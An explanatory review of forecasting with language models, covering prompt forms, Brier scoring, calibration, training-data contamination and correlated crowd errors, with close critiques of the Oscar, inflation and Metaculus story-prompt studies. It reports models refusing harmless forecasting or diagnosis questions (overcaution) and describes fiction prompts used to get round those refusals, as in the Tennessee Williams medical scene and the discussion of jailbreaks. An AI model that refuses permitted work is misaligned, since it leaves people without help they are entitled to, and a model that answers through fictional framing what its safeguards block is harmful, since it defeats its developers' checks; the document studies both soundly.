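# Narrative, persona and crowd prompting of language models for forecasting

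## How forecasts are drawn from a language model and scored

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. Training on very large amounts of text has made these programs good enough at this to answer questions, summarize documents and write stories. Since 2023, researchers have also asked them to forecast events such as elections, price rises and awards. Researchers usually use a direct prompt, which asks the model outright for a prediction or a probability.

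This works much better with newer models. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) compared models from 2023 and 2024 with the median forecasts of two groups of people. The best models did about as well as the median forecast of the general public and clearly worse than that of superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) reports that the leading models of late 2026, when they could search for news, roughly matched the betting odds on the prediction market Polymarket, although that comparison covers only 54 questions.

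Most of this work is meant to improve the model or its access to news. A smaller group of experiments changes only the form of the question.

### One question in four forms

Karger and colleagues give a typical forecasting question: will core inflation (the rise in consumer prices, excluding food and energy) be above 3% next month? A direct prompt contains the question, the rule for deciding the answer, and a request for a probability. The reply might be 35%.

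A persona prompt assigns the model a role, such as a superforecaster or an economist at a large bank, before asking it for a forecast. The wording of the forecasting question stays the same.

A future-narrative prompt asks the model for a scene set after the event rather than for a forecast. For instance, the scene might be a central banker's speech next spring that mentions the inflation figure as past fact. Each story gives a single outcome, such as 3.4%, with no probability attached. To get a probability, the researcher has to generate the story many times and count the outcomes. If 62 out of 100 stories put inflation above 3%, the forecast is a 62% chance that inflation will exceed 3%. That share measures how often the model writes an outcome, which may not match how often the outcome happens in reality.

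The remaining form is a crowd, in which the researcher collects many forecasts for the same question and combines them into one number. The crowd is called a simulated panel if a single model produces all the forecasts, each under a different persona, and a model crowd if several models contribute.

### Why one model gives different answers

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In a process called sampling, software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. A different token early in the answer can lead to a different line of argument, so the model might answer the inflation question with 30% on one run and 42% on the next. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison,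 Jeen and colleagues, 2026) gives two other reasons runs differ: a search tool may return different articles, and the computation has small numerical differences that users generally cannot switch off.

Changing the wording of a prompt changes the same probabilities, because the model computes every next token from text that includes the prompt. Bank economists and newspaper columnists write about inflation with different numbers and in a different tone, and a model trained on both will tend to continue a text in the manner its opening suggests.

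Changing the job title in a prompt adds no information about next month's inflation, because the model and any articles it can read stay the same. It can still change how the model uses the information it has. A persona might improve a forecast by drawing more attention to how often similar events happened in the past, or worsen it by bringing out a habit of sounding certain. Only a test can show which happens. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists sensitivity to small changes in the input among the negative findings about such forecasters. A prompt that includes last month's inflation figure does add information, and a story prompt can do so by accident if details of the scene hint at the outcome.

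### Where many forecasts come from, and how to pool them

Repeated samples from one model under one prompt differ only through randomness in sampling, search and computation. A simulated panel also varies the wording of the prompt, but the training data and the model's parameters stay fixed. The models in a crowd also have different parameters, and usually different developers and training methods, though their training texts probably overlap a great deal. All three methods produce a column of numbers that looks like a survey of forecasters, but how much information it contains depends on the method.

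The two common ways of turning the column into one forecast are the mean and the median. Suppose five forecasts of the inflation question are 5%, 60%, 62%, 65% and 70%. Their mean is 52.4% and their median is 62%. The median ignores how far the 5% forecast is from the rest, which is an advantage if that forecaster misread the question and a drawback if that forecaster alone noticed something important. Aitchison and colleagues take the mean. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), the best-known early study of a model crowd, took the median of twelve models' forecasts.

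### The Brier score and calibration

For yes-or-no questions the standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For N questions with forecasts p and outcomes y:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Suppose a model gives 80%, 60% and 30% on three questions, and only the first event happens. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.09. The score is their mean, 0.163, and lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a useful forecaster has to score below that. The best system that Wang and colleagues tested scored about 31% below this baseline, or near 0.17.

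The Brier score is also "strictly proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting its actual belief. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and says 70% expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 90% instead raises the expected score to 0.25, which is worse. Forecasters may still have other reasons to misreport their beliefs, such as the effect that announcing the forecast may have (the part of a forecast that depends on such effects is its strategic content). Strict propriety also gives less protection against misreporting when forecasters compete for first place. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that when many questions hinge on one event, such as an election, a forecaster who bets everything on one winner has a better chance of topping the ranking than a careful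 forecaster.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. Suppose a model gives 80% on ten questions and six of the events happen. Its Brier score on them is (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would get by giving 50% each time. Had it given 60% each time, it would have scored 0.24. Overconfidence therefore added 0.04 to its score, which is the square of the 20-point gap between 80% and 60%.

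Good calibration does not require much knowledge. A forecaster who knows only that inflation exceeded 3% in four months out of ten can say 40% every month and be well calibrated, without knowing which months are more likely to exceed 3%. Accuracy and calibration therefore do not always go together. Wang and colleagues sorted each model's forecasts into ten bins by stated probability, then averaged the gaps between the forecasts and how often the events happened, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts. Claude Opus 5.5 was nearly as accurate as GPT-6 Astra, but its average gap was 11 percentage points, compared with about 6 for GPT-6 Astra.

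### Training cutoffs and contamination

A score measures forecasting skill only if the forecaster did not already know the answer. Every test of a language model as a forecaster therefore depends in some way on the model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing.

The safest test uses questions that are still open, because their outcomes cannot leak to the model. Karger and colleagues built ForecastBench this way. Every two weeks, it releases 1,000 open questions with deadlines from a week to ten years away. The drawback is that the models under test may be out of date by the time enough questions have resolved.

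The alternative is a backtest, which uses questions that have already resolved but whose events came after the training cutoff. Wang and colleagues posed 287 questions as of July 1, 2026, and could score them immediately. The date that matters in such a test is when a fact became public. One of their questions was about British growth in the second quarter of 2026. The quarter had ended by July 1, but the official estimate wasn't published until August 13, so the question was fair.

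Contamination is knowledge of the outcome that reaches the model through its training data or the articles it receives. In a backtest, a model may "recall" the result, as *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) puts it, and a recalled answer looks exactly like a very good forecast. According to the same paper, telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date is a weak remedy, because models cannot reliably tell which of their knowledge is from before that date.

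Published training cutoffs are also unreliable, because developers often add newer material in later stages of training. Paleka and colleagues call them "more of a guideline than a guarantee". In one of their examples, a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 produced a reply denying knowledge of any meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When a prompt gave the cutoff as November 2023, the same model produced the correct date, November 15. This evidence is only suggestive, because newspapers were already discussing a possible visit that October and the date could have been a guess. Still, a change of wording in an indirect prompt that seems to improve a forecast may instead have led the model to recall the outcome from its training data.

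Search tools can also expose a model to information from after the forecast date. Paleka and colleagues limited a web search for "jan 6" to pages from before 2020 and got results about American politics, although the date was hardly associated with politics until the riot of January 2021. Some of the pages were misdated, and the search engine's ranking of the others reflected later events. Wang and colleagues used a second language model to screen roughly 300,000 web pages for later information, and it withheld 16% of them.

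Even the choice of questions can reveal answers. A question written in 2021 might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows the question resolved by 2025 can deduce that the answer is no.

### What an average of N forecasts is worth

Averaging forecasts helps because errors cancel. When one forecast is too high and another too low, their mean is closer to the truth than at least one of them. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* states that this requires independent and unbiased judgements. Language models trained on much the same text are unlikely to meet that condition fully, and a short derivation shows how much of the benefit is lost when they do not.

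Suppose N forecasts have errors that average zero, all with the same variance σ², and that the errors of any two forecasts have correlation r. The error of their mean then has variance

(σ² / N) × (1 + (N − 1) r)

Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, derive this expression and show that it still describes the typical group when variances and correlations differ, provided σ² and r stand for suitable averages. A mean of n independent forecasts would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters:

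n = N / (1 + (N − 1) r)

Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* traces this formula to Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). For twelve forecasts with r = 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 11 × 0.3 = 4.3, so n is 12 / 4.3, or about 2.8. With r = 0.8, the denominator is 9.8 and n is about 1.2. As N grows, n approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

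| Error correlation r | Worth of 12 forecasts | Worth of 100 forecasts | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Averaging the forecasts of human experts has the same limit. Diebold and colleagues studied the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists, and estimated that the errors of its inflation forecasts correlate at about 0.6. Averaging five economists' forecasts reduced the squared error of a single economist's forecast by 28 to 34%, depending on how far ahead they forecast, and averaging fifteen reduced it by only 33 to 39%. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) applied the formula to a panel of language models that compared answers rather than making forecasts. The panel had ten judges, made by running five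 models under two styles of prompt each. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

Repeated samples from one model seem to lie near the bottom of the table. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) averaged ten runs of a forecaster built on GPT-5.1, which lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. Applying the formula in reverse shows that those ten runs were worth about 1.07 independent forecasts. The model is not the only reason the gain is small. If an event with a true probability of 70% doesn't happen, every sensible forecaster's estimate will have been too high, so errors measured against yes-or-no outcomes are always partly correlated.

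The formula also assumes that errors average zero. If all twelve forecasters put the chance of high inflation ten points too low, the mean is also ten points too low, and adding more forecasters with the same bias does not correct it.

A crowd's dispersion, the spread of its forecasts on a question, does not show how correlated its members' errors are. Dispersion can be measured as soon as the forecasts are made, but error correlation is calculated across many questions, and only after they resolve. Suppose a "pessimist" persona always puts the chance of high inflation five percentage points higher than an "optimist" persona does. The two disagree on every question, yet their errors have a correlation of exactly 1.

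Aitchison and colleagues use an identity in which the squared error of a mean forecast equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of the members around the mean. Scattering forecasts around the same center does not improve the mean forecast, because it raises the members' average squared error by exactly the variance that is subtracted. For example, if three personas give probabilities of 60%, 70% and 80% that inflation will reach 3%, and it stays below 3%, their average squared error is 0.497 and the variance is 0.007. The mean forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.49, the same as if all three had answered 70%. Broomell and Budescu similarly report that adding human judges does not make the average any more informative about the event if all the judges share one underlying probability and differ only by random noise.

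A crowd needs members who are wrong on different questions. Even different models are more likely to be wrong on the same questions when they use the same sources. Wang and colleagues describe a film whose opening weekend every published forecast had overestimated. Models that searched for evidence found these forecasts, followed the consensus, and treated the few more cautious ones as unlikely extremes.

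## Stories set in the future: the 2022 Academy Awards and US inflation

In the spring of 2023, two economists at Baylor University tested whether ChatGPT forecasts better when it writes fiction. In *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, Pham and Cunningham (2024) report that GPT-4 named the winner of Best Actor at the 2022 Academy Awards in 19 of 100 trials when asked directly, and in 97 of 100 when asked to write a scene in which a family watches the ceremony.

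*Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?* (2024), a revised version with a more cautious title, replaced that paper three months after it appeared. It keeps the 2023 results and adds a repeat from May 2024 with newer models. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the accuracy figures no longer describe current ones. It still matters whether the stories improved the forecasts or only got the model to give one.

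### How the experiment worked

OpenAI gave September 2021 as the training cutoff of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so questions about 2022 amounted to a backtest.

For each award, Pham and Cunningham wrote two prompts. The direct prompt listed the nominees, asked which one was most likely to win, and told the model to consider the buzz around them and patterns from earlier years. The future-narrative prompt asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter reads out the same nominees. The scene had to end with the presenter announcing the winner.

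Two research assistants each entered every prompt 50 times per model, giving 100 answers per prompt from each model. They used separate accounts so that one assistant's conversations could not affect the other's. They collected the Oscar answers between April 1 and May 4, 2023, and the economic forecasts between May 11 and June 9. OpenAI began offering web search to paying ChatGPT users around May 12, but the assistants did not switch it on.

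To check that the models had no later information, the assistants also asked for facts that nobody could have predicted from text written in 2021. These were the last four teams in the 2022 US college basketball tournament, its winner, the winning lottery numbers on several dates, and the highest-grossing films of January to April 2022. Both models failed on all of them, with both direct prompts and stories.

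A story might help because it can draw an answer from a model that declines a direct question. When the researchers described a headache and blood in the urine and asked GPT-4 what was wrong, it declined to diagnose and recommended seeing a doctor. They then asked for a scene from a Tennessee Williams play in which a patient reports similar symptoms, and the doctor in the scene listed a urinary tract infection, kidney stones and cancer among the possible causes. The example is no evidence that the answer is accurate, because the researchers had made up the symptoms and there was no correct diagnosis to check it against.

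### Results for five awards

The table gives the share of trials in which each model named the actual winner.

| Award and winner | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, story | GPT-3.5, direct | GPT-3.5, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor (Will Smith) | 19% | 97% | 17% | 80% |
| Supporting Actress (Ariana DeBose) | 35% | 99% | 34% | 73% |
| Supporting Actor (Troy Kotsur) | 25% | 100% | 1% | 2% |
| Actress (Jessica Chastain) | 13% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
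| Picture (*Coda*) | 2% | 18% | 0% | 0% |

For every award, GPT-4 named the winner more often in stories, though it still rarely chose *Coda* for Best Picture. The revised paper also gives the Best Picture figures as 3% and 17% in one place. Pham and Cunningham suggest that Best Picture was harder because it has ten nominees instead of five. The Academy also chooses the winner by instant runoff, in which voters rank the films and the film with the fewest first-place votes drops out each round.

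GPT-3.5's results were much more mixed. It named J. K. Simmons Best Supporting Actor in 83% of its stories and Kotsur, the actual winner, in only 2%. For Best Actress, its most common answer changed from Kristen Stewart with the direct prompt (68%) to Olivia Colman with the story (69%), both of which were wrong.

If we treat the share of stories as a probability, GPT-3.5 gave Simmons an 83% chance, for a squared error of 0.69. Giving each of the five nominees 20% would have produced a squared error of 0.04 on Simmons.

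Post-training may be part of the reason for such overconfidence. In this stage, which follows the main training on text (pre-training), developers turn a language model into a chatbot by adjusting its answers using human ratings and other feedback. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice exam questions was very good before post-training and much worse afterwards. Exam questions are not forecasts, but this result is a reason to doubt that an outcome in 97% of stories has close to a 97% chance of happening.

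### Refusals counted as wrong answers

GPT-4 scored 19% on the direct prompt for Best Actor, but it was right in 73% of the trials in which it named a single nominee. It named one nominee in 26 of the 100 trials, choosing Smith 19 times and Denzel Washington 7 times. It named several nominees in another 26 trials and made no prediction in 48. A random pick from the five nominees would be right 20% of the time. Pham and Cunningham say that direct prompts often did worse than random guesses, but their percentages count every refusal as a wrong answer.

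The published figures allow the same calculation for some of the other awards, although in places they give only a range.

| Model and award | Direct trials without a single name | Winner's share of single names, direct | Winner's share of all stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Actor | 74 | 73% | 97% |
| GPT-4, Supporting Actress | 43 to 65 | 61% to 100% | 99% |
| GPT-4, Supporting Actor | 34 or 68 | 38% or 78% | 100% |
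| GPT-4, Actress | about 40 | about 22% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5, Actor | 83 | 100% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5, Supporting Actress | 39 to 66 | 56% to 100% | 73% |

The Supporting Actress figures are ranges because the paper does not report how many of the remaining answers named one other actress and how many named several. For Supporting Actor, it reports that GPT-4 gave multiple picks and no prediction "34% of the time", which could mean 34% combined or 34% each.

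For Best Actor, the correction shrinks the gap between GPT-4's story and direct prompts from 78 percentage points to 24. For GPT-3.5, the gap reverses. All 17 of its direct-prompt answers that named one actor named Will Smith, while 80% of its stories had him winning.

For Best Actress, by contrast, removing the refusals raises Chastain's share under the direct prompt only from 13% to about 22%, still far below the 42% in stories. Under the direct prompt, GPT-4 named both Stewart and Colman more often than Chastain, so the story seems to have changed which actress it named most often.

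The corrected shares may also be biased, because leaving out the refusals overstates the direct prompt's accuracy if GPT-4 named a single nominee mainly when one stood out. The experiment did not include a direct prompt that demanded exactly one name. Such a prompt would have made the comparison fairer, because the story prompt already demands one name by requiring the presenter to announce a winner.

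Pham and Cunningham offer refusal as one explanation for their results. They suspect that OpenAI deliberately made ChatGPT reluctant to predict because people could use good forecasts in ways its usage policies forbid. The policies allow writing stories but forbid gambling, automated high-stakes decisions and financial advice without professional review.

The reluctance may also have been an unintended effect of training. OpenAI acknowledges that post-training can make a model refuse harmless requests or hedge too much. Either way, the story would help by getting around the refusal, without changing the model's judgement about the Oscars.

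Their other explanation is that storytelling itself makes the forecasts more accurate. The process that leads a model to invent facts might also help it combine what it learned in training. They call this speculation because they tested only OpenAI's models and could not separate the effect of storytelling from that of OpenAI's restrictions.

### A hundred trials, five events

The 100 trials measure quite precisely how often GPT-4 writes a given name, but they are much weaker evidence of how well it forecasts, because all of them concern the same five awards, presented on one evening. Running the prompt another 100 times would have added little evidence of its forecasting ability.

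If we count the name each prompt produced most often as its answer for an award, the story made no difference to which awards GPT-3.5 got right. With both prompts, it was right about Actor and Supporting Actress and wrong about the other three awards.

GPT-4's stories were right about all four acting awards. Its direct answers were right about Actor and Supporting Actress and wrong about Actress. Whether they were right about Supporting Actor depends on how one reads the ambiguous 34%. The stories therefore corrected one, or possibly two, of the direct answers.

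A difference of one or two awards could easily be luck. A later experiment is a much better test of whether the effect is general, because it compared stories with direct prompts on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

### What the prompts and training data may have given away

Both the direct prompt and the story listed the nominees, which the Academy announced in early 2022, after the training cutoff. The list reduced the field from every eligible performance of the year to five. This helped both prompts equally, so it does not explain the gap between them. But it means the forecasts used some information from early 2022, even though the stated cutoff was September 2021.

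The Supporting Actor list may have revealed more. The nominees in the other four categories are in alphabetical order, but this list puts Kotsur, the eventual winner, first and the rest alphabetically after him. Published lists of past nominees often put the winner first, so the researchers may have copied the order from one.

GPT-4 chose Kotsur, the first name on the list, in all 100 stories. GPT-3.5 usually chose Simmons from the same list, so being listed first was not enough to determine the answer. Shuffling the names would have shown whether their order affected GPT-4's choice.

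The training data are a larger concern. OpenAI states that the vast majority of GPT-4's pre-training data ends in September 2021, but adds in a footnote that the pre-training and post-training data contain "a small amount of more recent data". Newspapers all over the world covered the ceremony after Will Smith slapped the comedian Chris Rock on stage shortly before winning, so even a small amount of later text might have included it. Lottery numbers and basketball results are less likely to appear in such a small sample, so the models' failure on those questions does not rule out a leak about the Oscars.

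DeBose's result is also hard to interpret. *West Side Story*, the film she won for, opened in December 2021, so GPT-4's training data should not include reviews of her performance. GPT-4 still named her in 99% of its stories. Contamination could explain this, but so could a sensible guess, because Rita Moreno won the same award for the same role in the 1961 film.

### The repeat in May 2024

The revised paper tries to settle the matter by rerunning the prompts on newer versions of both models. By May 2024, GPT-4's stated cutoff was December 2023, well after the ceremony, and GPT-3.5's was January 2022, about two months before it. The paper reports results for three of the five awards, again as the share of trials in which the model named the winner.

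| Award | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, story | GPT-3.5, direct | GPT-3.5, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Actress | 93% | 100% | 52% | 53% |
| Picture | 2% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Pham and Cunningham argue that GPT-4 did better in 2024 because its training data by then included the results, so the 2023 version must have made its predictions without them. According to the abstract of *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?*, comparing the two versions suggests that the earlier model was "forming predictions based solely on its training data".

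The argument is somewhat persuasive for Best Actress and Best Picture, where the share of correct stories rose from 42% and 18% to 100%. It is not persuasive for the other three awards, because GPT-4's stories had already named those winners 97%, 99% and 100% of the time in 2023, about what one would expect from a model that had seen the results.

The Best Picture result makes contamination a more serious worry. GPT-4's training data now included the winner, yet the model named *Coda* in only 2% of its answers to the direct prompt, compared with every story. The wording of the direct prompt may be responsible, since asking who is "most likely to win" invites a prediction even when the winner is known. Whatever the reason, if a few articles about the ceremony had leaked into the 2023 training data, stories would have beaten direct prompts in the same way, by drawing out the stored result without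 any improvement in forecasting.

GPT-3.5's results support the refusal explanation. In 2023 it failed to give a single name in 83 of 100 direct trials for Best Actor. In 2024 it named Smith every time, and the story prompt no longer had an advantage. The two prompts also did equally well on Best Picture and almost equally well on Best Actress. Pham and Cunningham nevertheless conclude that stories "consistently outperformed" direct prompts. In the 2024 results, this is true only for GPT-4, and only on two of the three awards.

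They also assume that the Oscar results were still missing from GPT-3.5's training data in 2024. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt this in *LLMLagBench*. They asked models 1,713 questions about news events between 2021 and 2025 and used a statistical method to find the dates at which the answers worsened.

Pęzik and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, a later version of GPT-3.5 than the one in the 2023 experiment. Its answers became worse for events from September 2021, the cutoff OpenAI stated for it, and worse again for events from April 2022. That pattern suggests the model had some knowledge of the months in between, which include the ceremony on March 27. This knowledge might explain why GPT-3.5 never named Chastain in 2023 but did so in about half the trials a year later. News from late 2021 and January 2022 could also have made her look like a stronger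 candidate. Pęzik and colleagues did not test the GPT-4 of 2023, so it is unknown whether its training data included the results.

Newer models have the same problem. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of techniques for generating computer code, notes that the pre-training data of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra ends in September 2025 and its post-training data in May 2026.

### Inflation and unemployment as told by Jerome Powell

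The second half of the 2023 experiment tested predictions of monthly US inflation and unemployment rates from September 2021 onwards. Both models refused the direct prompt in all 100 trials, so the results allow a comparison of different stories but cannot show whether stories are more accurate than direct prompts on economic questions.

In one story, an unnamed economist lectured undergraduates on the Phillips curve, the relationship between inflation and unemployment. In the other, Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, gave a speech in October 2022. Both characters stated the figures month by month, as past fact.

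Pham and Cunningham compared the inflation figures with actual inflation, as published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, and with household expectations from a University of Michigan survey. The two were far apart in this period. Prices rose 9.1% in the year to June 2022, while households expected about 5% for the year ahead.

The economist's forecasts were poor. Few of GPT-3.5's monthly ranges included either actual inflation or the Michigan figure. GPT-4's ranges included actual inflation in only four months and the Michigan figure in eight, mostly as an extreme outlier.

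The Powell character did better. GPT-4's range included the Michigan figure every month, but actual inflation was only an outlier in eight months, so its figures were closer to what households expected than to what happened. GPT-3.5's range included both series every month, mainly because it was so wide. Its median followed actual inflation until November 2021, then drifted down to about 3.75% by May 2022, when actual inflation was above 8%.

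The spread of GPT-4's answers is also strange. For October 2021, only a month after the cutoff, the middle 90% of its inflation figures ran from 2.5% to 6.25%. A forecaster with data up to August should be able to give a much narrower range, and should become less certain for later months, but GPT-4's spread stayed roughly the same for most of the year.

Checking whether a range includes the true value is a weak test, because a wide enough range always will. The paper reports no average error for the stories and does not compare them with a simple forecast, such as one that assumes the latest inflation rate will continue.

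The improvement may not be due to Powell's expertise, because the prompts differ in more than the speaker. Pham and Cunningham describe the switch as simply a change of speaker, but only the Powell prompt gives the date of the speech. It also makes monetary policy one of the speech's subjects, runs two months longer, and asks for an outlook at the end. The audiences differ too. A proper ablation would have changed only the speaker's name. Using Powell as the character also adds a complication, because a central banker can choose public words for their effect on the economy.

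A third story comes much closer to a controlled comparison because it kept the Powell prompt and added that Russia had invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, and that the US and Europe were leading an embargo on Russian oil and gas. The addition was true and relevant, and a reasonable forecaster would have raised the inflation forecast in response. GPT-4's median instead fell below both actual inflation and the Michigan figure. GPT-3.5's answers became more spread out, and their median was lower and flat at first, then jumped in March 2022.

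News of an invasion in February 2022 is no reason to think that inflation was lower in the autumn of 2021. The models may have given lower figures because a story about a sudden shock works better if things are calm beforehand. The experiment cannot confirm this. If it is true, story prompts have a general weakness, because details that make a scene more dramatic could change the figures for reasons unrelated to evidence.

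The unemployment forecasts were more accurate. GPT-4's Powell character gave a narrow range that included the true rate every month, and the median forecast followed the rate's decline over the year. GPT-4's economist was also usually close until about March 2022. GPT-3.5's Powell character overestimated unemployment in most months. Adding the invasion to the prompt made little difference to GPT-3.5's forecasts and made GPT-4's worse. Unemployment fell fairly steadily during this period, so extending the trend might have worked just as well.

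In the 2024 repeat, GPT-4's training data included all of these figures. Its Powell character stated the official unemployment rate correctly in every trial but still did not get inflation right. Pham and Cunningham point out that there is one standard unemployment rate but several measures of inflation, and that they did not specify which one in their prompt. The 2023 inflation forecasts have the same ambiguity, which may account for some of their apparent error.

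## Stories against direct questions on 464 Metaculus questions

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) used 464 questions, where the Oscars study used five awards, and found the opposite result. On the main set of questions, eleven of twelve models forecast less accurately when they wrote a story than when they answered a direct prompt. Lu was also interested in "jailbreaks", prompts that use fiction or other tricks to get answers a chatbot would normally refuse to give. If fiction makes answers less accurate, jailbroken answers deserve less trust.

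### Questions, news and models

The main set has 334 yes-or-no Metaculus questions from July to September 2024. Lu held out another 130, from October and November, as a check. About a third of all the questions are about politics and a quarter are about economics. One question was whether Tesla's shares would close at $230 or more on September 30, 2024. On average, questions resolved 38 days after the models forecast them.

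Lu illustrates why the number of questions matters by citing a calculation in which a forecaster with random errors beats a perfect one in 24% of tournaments with 50 questions.

All twelve models had stated training cutoffs before the first question, though the DeepSeek models' cutoff was three days before. To bring the models up to date, Lu gave them summaries of about 30 news articles per question, dating back as far as 60 days before the question opened. The summaries were the same under both prompts. Each model answered each prompt five times per question, and the scores below use the median of the five answers.

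For the main set, Lu collected the articles after the questions had resolved and relied on a publication-date filter, so a later edit to an old article could have revealed an outcome. For the hold-out set, Lu collected them on the day each question opened. With the direct prompt, the average Brier score across the twelve models was almost the same on both sets (0.183 and 0.184), so there is no sign that leaked news helped much.

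### The two prompts

The direct prompt tells the model that it is a superforecaster and that its goal is to minimize its Brier score. It asks for the strongest arguments on each side, a starting estimate based on similar past events, an adjustment for recent news, and a range before the final probability.

One question was whether the US Department of Agriculture would close a recall of liquid egg products before October 1, 2024. OpenAI's o3 started from an estimate that 85% of similar recalls close within three months, though it gave no source for that figure. It subtracted ten points for possible delays and its own uncertainty, then added five because the recall was small and two weeks remained, for a final answer of 80%. The recall closed in time, so o3's squared error was 0.04. GPT-4o-mini answered 30%, for a squared error of 0.49.

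The story prompt asks for a film script of under 150 words, set the day after the question is due to resolve. In the script, Nate Silver, known for his election forecasts, discusses the outcome with Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made superforecasters famous. One of them says whether the event happened and gives the probability that their models had assigned to it. That probability must be above 50% if the event happened and below 50% if it didn't.

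The prompt also says that the experts' models are "NEVER wrong on any topic". Lu found that without such strong wording, the experts in the script sometimes admitted that their prediction was wrong. Such a script contains two conflicting forecasts. If the experts gave an event a 20% chance and it then happens in the story, it is unclear whether the model's forecast is 20% or that the event will happen.

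The wording makes the ending and the probability agree but leaves the size of the probability unclear. Experts who are never wrong could have given an event 55% or 99% before it happened. According to the prompt, the probabilities should also reflect what actually happened, which seems to require numbers close to 0% or 100%. If a model estimates an event at 70% but has Silver say "95%", its expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to about 0.27.

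Pham and Cunningham avoided this problem by counting how often each outcome occurred in 100 stories. Lu's method needs far fewer stories, but it depends on a fictional expert's recollection of an earlier forecast.

One of Lu's prompts gives the model the role of a superforecaster, and the other has it write lines for two famous experts. Because both use expertise, the study cannot show what a persona adds. It compares an instruction to forecast with a request for fiction. The superforecaster instruction may not matter much, since *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) found that changing the prompt had a negligible effect on accuracy overall.

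### Results

The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Model | Main set, direct | Main set, story | Hold-out, direct | Hold-out, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 | 0.138 | 0.154 |
| o3-pro | 0.139 | 0.203 | 0.131 | 0.172 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 | 0.158 | 0.169 |
| o4-mini | 0.159 | 0.198 | 0.163 | 0.198 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 0.180 | 0.269 | 0.184 | 0.268 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
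| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 | 0.177 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 | 0.193 | 0.190 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.195 | 0.242 | 0.189 | 0.221 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.195 | 0.245 | 0.199 | 0.227 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.207 | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.179 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.274 | 0.305 | 0.278 | 0.307 |

On the main set, stories raised the average score across the twelve models by 0.040, where lower is better. o3 with a story did slightly worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, with the direct prompt. DeepSeek v3 scored worse with stories than 0.25, the score a forecaster gets by always saying 50%.

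Qwen3-235B was the only model on the main set that did better with stories, by 0.005, well within the margin of error. Lu gives a standard error for each score but not for the difference between prompts. If we treat a model's two scores as independent, stories were worse by at least two standard errors for six models: o3, o3-pro, both Anthropic models and both DeepSeek models. Assuming independence probably overstates the uncertainty in the difference, because both prompts used the same questions.

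Stories hurt accuracy less on the hold-out set, where they raised the average score by 0.030. Ten of the twelve models still did worse with stories, but both Qwen3 models did better, and Qwen3-32B improved from 0.215 to 0.179. With only 130 questions, these two exceptions could be chance, but overconfidence might also explain them. With direct prompts, Qwen3-32B gave near-certain forecasts for events that happened about half the time. A story that made its forecasts less extreme would improve its score even if it added no insight.

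Stories made the two Claude models far too cautious, so that they gave about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time. On such events, a forecast of 50% has an expected score of 0.25, compared with 0.16 for a forecast of 80%. This is surprising because the prompt described experts who are never wrong. It suggests that telling a model its characters are accurate does not make it write confident forecasts for them.

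Stories did the most harm on the 82 economic questions in the main set. o3's score on these worsened from 0.135 to 0.294, which accounts for about 60% of its total loss from stories. But its economic score hardly changed on the hold-out set (0.155 and 0.156), so it is too early to conclude that stories are especially bad for economic questions.

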